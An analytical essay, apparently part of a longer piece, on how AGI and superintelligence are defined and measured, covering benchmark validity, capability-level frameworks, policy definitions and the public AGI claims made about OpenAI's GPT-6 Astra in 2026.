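Supporters of task-based definitions can also reply that scientists often measure things before they understand them. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the example of temperature. People first judged heat by touch, then noticed that mercury expands as things feel hotter. Mercury readings were more consistent than touch, and physicists later explained them with the kinetic theory of heat. By then people could use a thermometer to correct judgments made by touch, even though such judgments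 had first justified using it.

Cronbach and Meehl thought that intelligence testing had developed in a similar way. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the test and looked for another explanation for the poor schoolwork.

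The history of the thermometer shows how hard the early steps were. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, compares thermometers filled with different liquids. All read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but when mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26. In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which was right by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. His calculation assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, which nobody could check without a thermometer they already trusted.

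In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without a theory of heat by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 and one made with another read 354. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other. Regnault's test relied on little more than the principle that a body can't have two temperatures at once.

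The essay *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties* concludes that when differently designed measures agree, they are probably tracking one real property. AI benchmarks pass a weak version of this test. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 post, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on intelligence tests. But the scores show only which model is better, not by how much.

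The post's example is METR's "time horizon", which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. If equal steps on that scale were equal steps in ability, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI. This undermines statements such as "GPT-5 is 57 percent of the way to AGI", which assume equal steps. It is less of a problem for a pass mark, because examiners only need to tell whether a system is above or below it.

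The comparison with thermometers fails in other ways. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties* acknowledges that a measure of AI capability depends on which tasks one cares about, since one model may be better at programming in Python and another at translating Latin. Temperature doesn't depend on such a choice. Thermometer makers could also calibrate their instruments with melting ice, whereas "human level" varies with the human and the task.

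The measures also give conflicting results in cases that matter for deciding whether a model is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month that Epoch AI found the model's Astra version below the employee standard on every task tested. Finally, AI companies train their models to do well on tests, a problem that has no equivalent in measuring temperature.

The thermometer shows that people can measure something before they understand it, but not that general intelligence is a single thing that a good instrument could measure.

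### What a pass would indicate

A task-based definition may not need intelligence to be a single thing. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish four types of validity, two of which matter here. A test has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the material the examiner cares about. Construct validity matters when the examiner treats the score as a sign of some underlying attribute that the test doesn't define. An employer who watches an applicant keep accounts is sampling the job, while one who asks the applicant to arrange coloured blocks hopes the result indicates some other ability.

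"This system can do at least 80 percent of the tasks in the pool" is a claim about content, which examiners can defend without a theory of intelligence by publishing the pool and drawing tasks at random. "This system is generally intelligent" normally also requires construct validity, meaning evidence that the tasks measure general intelligence. A definer may instead stipulate that "generally intelligent" means just that a system passes the test, and that stipulation needs only to be useful.

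But people want to use the verdict to predict what a system can do outside the pool of tasks, such as run a laboratory or learn a job that doesn't exist yet. That treats the tasks as signs of other abilities, so whoever chose them must have had a view of what they indicate. The coffee test, for example, was appealing because finding one's way around a stranger's kitchen seemed to require a flexible mind.

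Examiners can test such a view, though it takes work. In a hypothetical test of anxiety that Cronbach and Meehl describe, scores should correlate with other signs of anxiety, such as friends' ratings of how tense somebody is, but not with signs of a rival explanation, such as academic ambition. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies these two requirements, called convergent and discriminant validity, to language models. Systems that pass a list of AGI tasks should also do better at unfamiliar kinds of work, and their scores shouldn't depend on irrelevant features such as how the examiner words a question.

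Few developers of AI benchmarks properly define what they measure and show that their benchmarks measure it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or none, and nearly half offered no argument or evidence that they measured it. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues add in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (2026) that people often confuse a capability with a performance. A capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped, so examiners have to infer it from what a system does under varied conditions.

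The inference is hardest in the situations that matter most, where the task is not well specified. *Pathways to AGI* observes that benchmarks usually test "closed worlds", in which the task is well specified, while claims of AGI suggest that a system can cope with an open world.

Choosing tasks also involves values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that leaving out physical tasks is a judgment about which abilities matter, as is counting only work that earns money. They find such judgments even in proposals that aim to be neutral, including the one by Adams and colleagues. Taking tasks from an existing database still involves a judgment, because somebody has to choose the database. Proponents of a task-based definition can therefore do without a theory of intelligence, but they have to state the purpose of their list and show that the tasks suit it.

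### The proposal to drop the word

If the purpose is what matters, people could name it directly and stop talking about AGI. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that AGI was supposed to give the field a shared goal but has caused controversy instead. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that the term was no longer useful.

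Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI systems could only do things like read zip codes or detect credit card fraud, they were far from meeting any definition of AGI, so the term indicated a clear enough direction. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others, so the term now misleads. One person may use it to mean OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, while another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans. Toner doesn't object to fuzzy words in general, such as "love" and "justice".

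People who expect AGI to change everything should instead say which event they expect to cause the change. The table lists Toner's four suggestions and, for each, a decision that an examiner would still have to make.

| Milestone | Why it would matter | What an examiner would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | Could lead to an intelligence explosion | Whether people may still set goals and approve spending |
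| AI as adaptable as humans | Could cause massive, permanent job losses | Which skills to test, and how much practice to allow |
| Self-sufficient AI | Would no longer need humans for energy, chips or anything else | How long it must manage without help |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | Should change how people treat it | What consciousness is and how to detect it |

Not all of these are improvements. "As adaptable as humans" is very close to ARC Prize's definition of AGI, so it brings back the same disputes. Consciousness is probably harder to define than intelligence. The other two are much better, because an examiner could check who is doing the research, or running the power stations and chip factories. Each also comes with a reason to care about it, which most definitions of AGI lack.

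Toner still finds "superintelligence" a useful term for AI far beyond today's. The term is also fuzzy, but current systems are far enough from superintelligence that it points in a clear direction, as "AGI" did twenty years ago. One reader commented that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing.

### Vague up close, or incoherent all along

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answered in June 2026 that a destination isn't incoherent just because it becomes vague as you approach it. A family driving from Scotland to London knows where it is going. On the outskirts, two passengers may disagree about whether they have arrived, because one means Greater London and the other means the centre, but neither would conclude that London doesn't exist.

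Irving's point is a good answer to anyone who infers that AGI was always a meaningless goal, but a weaker one to Toner, who accepts that the term was once useful and complains that it no longer is. The vagueness matters more when the definitions are further apart. London's outskirts are perhaps an hour from its centre, but jaggedness may mean that AI meets one definition of AGI years before it meets the next. Irving's point also does not resolve Mitchell's doubt, because a coherent goal and an incoherent one could both look vague from nearby.

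Some writers on the risks of advanced AI make the stronger claim that general intelligence is a real and distinct kind of thing, which humans have and chimpanzees and calculators don't. If so, we can refer to it without a definition, as people referred to gold before anyone knew its chemistry. A system could also pass many tests while only approximating general intelligence.

They compare this with a formula that approximates a mathematical function well near one point but poorly further away. For example, x − x³/6 is close to the sine of x when x is small, and at x = 0.5 both are about 0.479. At x = 3, the sine is about 0.14, but the formula gives −1.5. Similarly, a language model might match people on work that resembles its training data but fail on very different work, and an examiner who tested only familiar work would not see those failures.

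Alternatively, intelligence may be many abilities with no common core. Benchmark scores rise together, but this is only weak evidence against that view. Newer models usually have more computing power and training data, which could improve many unrelated skills at once, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age. The evidence would be stronger if systems that passed a broad list of tasks also did well at kinds of work that nobody had listed or trained them for.

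Goldsmiths tested for gold by a metal's weight and the streak it left on a touchstone long before chemists knew what gold was. If general intelligence is a real kind, as gold is, a task list is a similar sort of test, and a later theory might show that some systems passed without being generally intelligent. If it isn't a real kind, no theory could show that, and people can judge a list only by how well it serves the purpose they chose it for.

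## Where AGI ends and superintelligence begins

A task list with a single pass mark separates AGIs from all other systems, but it doesn't distinguish superintelligence from AGI. To do that, examiners need a second, higher pass mark or a list of harder tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind made the best-known attempt to put both terms on one scale.

### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a framework called "Levels of AGI", which rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

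| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None at the time |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None at the time |
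| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, a Go program | None at the time |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100 percent of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None at the time; this is ASI |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so examiners compare a system's English prose only with that of adults fluent and literate in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues rated it an Emerging AGI.

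"Levels of AGI" places other people's definitions on its scale. It puts Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 definition at Emerging, Shane Legg's early definition at Competent, and the one in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. People who use the term "AGI" can therefore mean systems that are three levels apart.

Autonomy has its own scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people can still choose to give a capable system little autonomy.

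Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and how many a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, because people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. They also write that one can show a system isn't an AGI just by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't, but with a pass mark below 100 percent, a critic would have to find many such tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper, tries to supply the missing measurements using ten faculties. Aguilera Briones objects that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that no fixed procedure governs revisions, so the laboratory that wrote the scale can change it at its own discretion.

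The top two levels are further apart than the numbers 99 and 100 make them look. In a profession with a million members, 10,000 people are above the 99th percentile, probably including nearly everyone who has changed the field, so a system could improve a great deal and still be at Level 4. It becomes Superhuman, or Level 5, once it is even slightly better than the best person. Because a level depends on *most* tasks, a Level 5 system could still fail at a few things that any adult can do.

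### Degrees of generality

The framework has five grades of AI performance but only two of generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that generality also comes in degrees, and that forecasting an AI agent's effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose a scale from G.0 to G.5. A G.1 agent can do one task, such as playing a particular game, and a G.2 agent can do a family of related tasks, such as playing board games. A G.3 agent can work in several different domains, a G.4 agent in most human cognitive domains, and a G.5 agent in all of them.

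They put AlphaGo at G.1 and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. Giving the last two the same grade suggests the scale is still too coarse in the range where most current disputes lie. The scale also doesn't specify how well an agent must perform. It requires an agent to "successfully operate" in a domain, which could mean anything from barely coping to outperforming specialists.

A system's breadth depends on the standard of performance used to measure it. The invented system in the first section matches the median adult on 90 of 100 tasks, so it is very general by that standard, but it is fairly narrow compared with the top one percent of professionals. A better report would give a system's breadth at each level of performance, and AGI and superintelligence would then be two points on one curve. A system would become an AGI when its breadth was high enough at the chosen human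 level, and a superintelligence when its breadth was still high at a level beyond the best human.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets minimum scores for generality that rise from 0.3 to 1. However, a system must also keep gaining capability for the resources it uses to count even as a "Baby AGI". This makes self-improvement part of reaching AGI, whereas I. J. Good argued that it would take machines far beyond human level.

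### Which humans set the line

Writers compare AI systems with different groups of people, so what one calls superintelligence another may call AGI. Thompson, in *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, sets AGI at the level of the median human and ASI at that of an expert in practically any field. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or beat top experts at essentially everything. A system that was merely expert in most fields would be close to ASI under Thompson's definition but at best a partial AGI under Aguirre's.

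The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids the word "AGI". Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists the group's milestones, which include an AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To meet the group's definition of ASI, an AI must be twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

| Source | Standard for AGI | Standard for superintelligence |
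|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Median human | An expert, in practically any field |
| Genewein and colleagues | Roughly the median human, on most cognitive tasks | Large organisations of humans |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Median skilled adult, on most tasks | Every human |
| Keep the Future Human, full AGI | Top experts | Humanity's collective expertise |
| AI Futures Project, cited by Todd | Not used | Twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional |

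Chess gives a rough idea of what the AI Futures standard would require. A typical grandmaster is rated about 2,500 and the best player about 2,850, a gap of 350 points. A superintelligent player would have to be twice as far above the best player, 700 points, which means a rating of 3,550. The strongest programs would only just qualify, with ratings of about 3,600 on separate lists that aren't strictly comparable. Most work has no such scale, so "twice as far" means very little there.

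Comparing a machine with an organisation raises the standard a lot for some tasks and hardly at all for others. No individual could design an airliner, but thousands of engineers can divide up the work. Chess doesn't divide up like that, and in 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet.

Genewein and colleagues describe a path to superintelligence in which many AGIs, possibly copies of one agent, coordinate as an organisation. Human organisations need hierarchies partly because people communicate slowly, whereas copies could exchange information fast enough to plan centrally. A company could then move from AGI to ASI without building a better model, by running more copies and coordinating them well. Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded companies because they aren't single intellects. It isn't obvious whether a million coordinated copies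 would be a single intellect, so the single-system rule affects where superintelligence begins as well as where AGI begins.

The comparison also depends on which tools the humans may use. Morris and colleagues leave this open but point out that the fair comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern safety technology. A definition of ASI has to limit these tools. If human experts may use the system being tested, they can copy its answers and tie with it, so no system could outperform all humans.

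### A standard that every human would fail

People are the usual example of general intelligence, but no person has ever matched the top expert in every field. A definition that demands this can't be describing the intelligence people have. Calling that standard "human level" also leads the public to think AI is further from human abilities than it is.

Todd defends comparing machines with skilled people by arguing that employers don't hire at random. A machine that drafts contracts better than a randomly chosen adult may still be useless to a law firm. That's a good reason to compare machines with specialists when the question is about jobs. But this standard requires one machine to do every job, when each specialist is good at only one.

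A machine that matched the best cardiologist, the best tax lawyer and the best structural engineer would be more capable than any one person, even if it never beat any of the three at their own work. *Keep the Future Human* concedes this and compares full AGI to a large collection of top experts combined. So a definition of AGI that requires this much ability includes much of what people mean by superintelligence.

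Ordinary people and specialists are both reasonable comparisons for machines, depending on what a test is meant to measure. Ordinary people should be able to pass a test for the kind of generality people have, while a test of whether a machine could replace a workforce should compare it with the workers in that workforce. Reporting the result of one test as if it were the result of the other is misleading.

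### The view that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their 2023 case solely on the breadth of language models, which could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that he thinks language was the turning point because predicting the next word of a text, though a narrow task, takes a great deal of knowledge about the world to do well. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. He accepts that people are different, since some who lose their speech to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

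Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but also want to measure performance. If a model can write code but isn't reliably correct, they don't think its generality is good enough yet. The two sides could agree on every fact about the 2023 models and still disagree about whether Level 1 should be called AGI.

A comment in *Nature* in February 2026 set a higher bar and reached the same conclusion. Its authors were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics from philosophy, linguistics and computer science. As Johnson describes in a University of California article, they sort the evidence into three tiers:

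- the Turing-test tier, with basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- the expert tier, with olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning;
- the superhuman tier, with revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They argue that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third because few humans reach it. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or a human-like mind. Chen told Johnson that the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence".

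They treat several familiar objections as double standards. One objection is that models make things up, but people also have false memories. Another is that models act only when asked, but the Oracle of Delphi also waited for questions. A third is that models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year.

Philosophers who commented on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were mostly unconvinced. Daniel Story noticed that the *Nature* comment starts by defining AGI in human terms, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismisses the requirement of a body as a bias towards humans. Tim Maudlin objected that an enormous table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He added that treating the same behaviour differently in a person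 and a computer isn't bias, because how a thing came about is relevant evidence.

Maudlin's table doesn't undermine a definition under which passing is enough, but his point about evidence is harder to answer. The *Nature* article notes that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models now provide. That is true, but a person who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly keep an appointment book, and we can't assume the same of a machine. Examiners therefore have good reason to ask for more evidence from a machine, even if they hold it to the same standard.

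Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that the claim depends on redefining what AGI has historically meant. But AGI has had more than one historical meaning. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition required systems that could run industrial and military operations, which the models of early 2026 could not do. The term was also used as a book title to contrast with narrow AI, and that sense sets a much lower bar.

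Musser quotes Agüera y Arcas as saying that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call artificial superintelligence (ASI). Joscha Bach, an early user of the term "AGI", told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn and reason much better. Bach was explaining why current machines don't count as general, but the system he described would surpass every human learner.

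Todd sees a risk in declaring early that AGI has arrived. If life then goes on as before, people may stop worrying about the systems that could really change things. But reserving the term for superintelligence would leave no name for the stage at which there is still time to prepare.

### Whether the stages come in order

The philosopher Susan Schneider rejects the familiar story in which AI goes from narrow to human-level to superintelligent, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Schneider describes "savant" systems, which leap past people in some areas while remaining far below them in others.

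Late-2026 systems look much more like savants than like the middle stage of the story. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations settled a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, so on that one problem a machine outdid the whole profession. Yet none of the models Epoch AI tested in November met its employee standard on any task. After using GPT-6 Astra (not the model behind the proof), Ben Goertzel told Musser that it was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself.

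If both definitions use the same tasks and require the same share of them, a system can't be a superintelligence without also being an AGI, since a system that beats everyone also beats the median. But systems can be superhuman at some tasks before any system qualifies as an AGI.

Suppose AI always takes two years to go from the median professional's level to beyond the best human's, but reaches the median level at different times for different work. It matches the median professional at mathematics in 2025, at programming in 2026 and at managing long projects in 2030. If a definition requires all three, AGI arrives in 2030 and ASI in 2032. By 2032, AI has been better than any mathematician for five years. The wait between AGI and ASI depends entirely on the last ability to develop, and can't be used to predict when the first superhuman effects appear.

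The slowest ability might also catch up faster than the others did. Todd thinks AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and gives this about a 25 percent chance of happening before 2029. Todd also thinks fully general AI might follow soon afterwards. Superhuman skill in one field would then come before AGI and help to produce it, which is the reverse of the order people usually expect.

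Metaculus forecasters expect a fairly short interval between weak AGI and the first superintelligence. In October 2025, the page for Anthony's question on weak AGI showed a median of 32.8 months from 332 forecasters, with a range of 9.46 to 135 months. By the second half of 2026, the median had fallen to 28.1 months. Adding each median to the weak AGI median of the time gives superintelligence dates of July 2030 and January 2030. The expected date therefore seems to have moved about half a year earlier, mostly because the expected interval shrank.

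That interval is a poor measure of the distance between human-level and superhuman AI. It starts only when a system passes the four tests for weak AGI, so running the tests a year later would shorten the interval by a year, even if AI developed exactly as before.

### Definitions in a campaign and a bill

Some people now want governments to base policy on the line between AGI and superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute released a *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, according to Asia Times. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

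The demand doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

Three weeks earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which has a very different definition. Under the bill, an artificial superintelligence is an AI that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them.

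| | Statement | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | All humans | "Human" performance |
| Level | Significantly outperform | Match or exceed |
| Tasks | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Most domains or tasks |
| Other conditions | None | Can work autonomously for long stretches; could potentially modify itself in ways that might escape human control |
| What follows | A ban on development, if governments agree | Government assessments and proposals for oversight |

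The bill sets the same performance threshold for superintelligence as Google DeepMind sets for AGI, which is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The bill's other conditions make its definition stricter, but with odd results. They would exclude a system far more capable than any human if it could not modify itself, but could include one that only matched people at most tasks if it might rewrite itself and evade control. The senators have defined superintelligence partly by its danger, which makes sense in a bill about risk but would confuse anyone who uses the word for a level of ability.

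The U.S. Senate bill's loose wording about superintelligence does limited harm, because the bill's main duties don't depend on it. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme if they trained a system with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for refusing. The bill uses "superintelligence" mainly to describe what officials should look out for, though the options they must prepare include nationalisation.

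The definition would matter far more in a ban. "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together, which is a much higher standard. Requiring a system to beat all humans at essentially everything makes a company cautious about announcing superintelligence, but a ban with the same wording would permit a system that beats all humans at designing weapons and fails at an ordinary task such as planning a holiday. Because the ban is on development, regulators would also need to act before there was a finished system to test. They could count computing operations in advance, although these are a crude measure of ability.

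### A task list for superintelligence

A list of tasks for AGI can use work that people already do. For superintelligence, examiners need work that people can't do, or can't do nearly as well, and somebody then has to judge the results.

*ASI-Bench* (2026) contains 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields, which more than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours building. It tests how much a system can do on its own by giving it less and less guidance on methods for the same project. This is a good test of independent research, but because experts designed the projects and checked the scoring, a perfect score would not show that a system can do research beyond human reach. Genewein and colleagues want tests of ASI that can measure performance above the level of human experts, and one option they raise is to have AI systems set problems for other systems to solve.

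Judges don't always need to be as able as the system they judge. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. A club chess player may not understand why a grandmaster's move is good but can see who won. A list of tasks for ASI could consist largely of work whose results are easier to check than to produce.

| Kind of task | Example | How people could judge it | What could still mislead them |
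|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to solve, easy to check | Prove theorems from a published list of open problems | Run a proof checker | The formal statement may not match the original problem |
| Forecasting | Predict the results of hundreds of planned experiments | Wait for the results | A short run of successes may be luck |
| Contests | Out-negotiate the best human teams | Apply rules agreed beforehand | The best people may not take part |
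| Invention | Design a better battery | Build it and measure it | Some faults take years to appear |
| Judgment | Draft a constitution for a new country | No reliable method | The most persuasive draft may not be the best |

Open problems are attractive tests of superintelligence because the human score is already known. Specialists have tried and failed to solve them, often for decades, so an AI would be compared with something like a whole profession. As with AGI tasks, examiners would have to fix the list of problems in advance so that a company couldn't advertise only its successes.

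Choosing a pass mark for a superintelligence list would also be difficult. People have already done every task on an AGI list, so a failure counts against the system. But some open problems on a superintelligence list may have no solution that anyone could find, and some inventions may be physically impossible. If a system solves 30 problems out of 100, nobody knows whether all of the other 70 could have been solved or only 5 of them.

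The tasks in the last row of the table are the hardest to judge, and they include much of what people would want a superintelligence for. Readers can recognise a better legal argument or economic policy only up to a point, and beyond it they may reward confidence instead. Using other AI systems as judges doesn't yet solve this, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A task list could therefore show that a system is superhuman on tasks where a physical outcome, a match against an opponent or a proof checker determines the result. To judge its wisdom, which Bostrom included in his original definition, people would have to wait to see how its advice turned out.

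## One system, several verdicts: the AGI claims about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, several prominent people said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was, or might be, the first AGI. Neither of the two best-known claims came with a definition. Astra is a good test case for definitions of AGI because a lot of evidence about it is public and each definition can be applied to the same system.

### What Brockman, Huang, Altman and Marcus said

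Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke first, at a press briefing on 3 September, the day of the release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said "I think it might be about this model", and that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes his most direct remark: "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

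Of Brockman's remarks, only "we're there" commits him to the view that AGI already exists, and he offered it as a personal opinion. His remark about an era is much harder to test. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, compares the AGI era to the smartphone era, which began before any phone had all the features of today's phones. By that reasoning, an AGI era could begin before AGI exists, so no failure by Astra could refute the claim.

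Brockman was less definite about the model in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which he recorded before the announcement. He expected AI to cross "most people's AGI threshold" with Astra, the model before it or the one after it. He also said that OpenAI had once imagined a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that it hadn't turned out like that. (The AGI Society gives this interview as the source for "we're there", but Brockman said that at the briefing.)

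Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without qualification. He wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the Texas site where OpenAI trained Astra. The rest of the post was about the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips used in the training and the 400,000 to follow.

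It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, and if the first was right, AGI existed before Astra. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the first, made in March, which recent research papers contradicted. According to TechSpot, Huang based the March claim on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, Information Age reports. He also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close, but he saw no significance in declaring it and said that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

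Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Forrester finds this inconsistent, because Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which uses different tests. The two standards are compatible if the bet sets a sufficient but not necessary condition for AGI, but Marcus's case would have been clearer if he had chosen one.

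Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures would refute only a claim that Astra matches *all* human abilities. The Spanish AI researcher López de Mántaras, in *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, called the AGI claims a marketing strategy to attract investment. That motive may explain why people made them so readily, but it isn't evidence about what Astra can do.

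### Whether OpenAI declared AGI under its charter

Some reports went further than Brockman had. The news aggregator Kagi News (2026) wrote that OpenAI said Astra had crossed the AGI threshold, which it defined in the charter's words. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company considered Astra the likely start of AGI, and also quoted the charter.

OpenAI made no such declaration. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account in The New Stack of Brockman being asked directly whether the company was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The Next Web adds that OpenAI's official account did not use the term in its launch posts, which listed benchmark results. The reports seem to have combined a remark by Brockman, the company's president, with a definition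 he had not mentioned.

Fortune and The Next Web linked the claim to different definitions of AGI. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that does *all* economically valuable work at least as well as humans. The Next Web gave the charter's definition as "systems generally smarter than humans", but OpenAI used that wording elsewhere. The charter itself requires AGI to outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work. Under Fortune's version, one job that Astra can't do would refute the claim.

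Under the October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel would have had to verify a declaration of AGI. If Brockman's answer was accurate, the AGI trigger was gone, and he could give his opinion without having to defend it to a panel. ThePrint still describes the charter threshold as part of OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft and Amazon, which conflicts with Brockman's answer. The full contracts are not public.

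### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which is associated with a conference and a journal on AGI, published the most systematic response. Because neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, the society listed tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed and looked for Astra's public results on each, without running any tests itself.

The older entries come from a survey presented at the society's 2020 conference. They include Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, the robot student test and Nilsson's employment test. Another is the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to originate something its designers can't explain from its design. The society added newer measures, including ARC-AGI, METR's task durations, Google DeepMind's levels, and tests involving Atari games, robots, self-driving cars and automated science. It included the Marcus–Brundage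 tasks because Marcus had cited them against Huang.

Many of these have no result for Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models, and it states that several other proposed dimensions of intelligence have had no direct evaluation on Astra at all. Astra's results come mostly from recent benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
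|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

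If these seven benchmarks were the task list, Astra would pass six with a pass mark of 50 percent on each. With a pass mark of 90 percent, it would pass one or two, depending on the harness used for ARC-AGI-3. Neither count means much, because the benchmarks were not drawn from a declared pool and most of the scores have no human score for comparison. For example, Astra's 41.4 percent on office workflows could be far below an office worker's score or close to it.

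Franzen reports that the OSWorld result covers an offline subset of the benchmark. On that subset, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7 percent. That is a solid improvement, but it hardly looks like the difference between a system that isn't an AGI and one that is. Astra also trailed several Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam and on a broad index of benchmark results, according to TechSpot. Anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its general benchmark scores should probably say the same of those Claude models.

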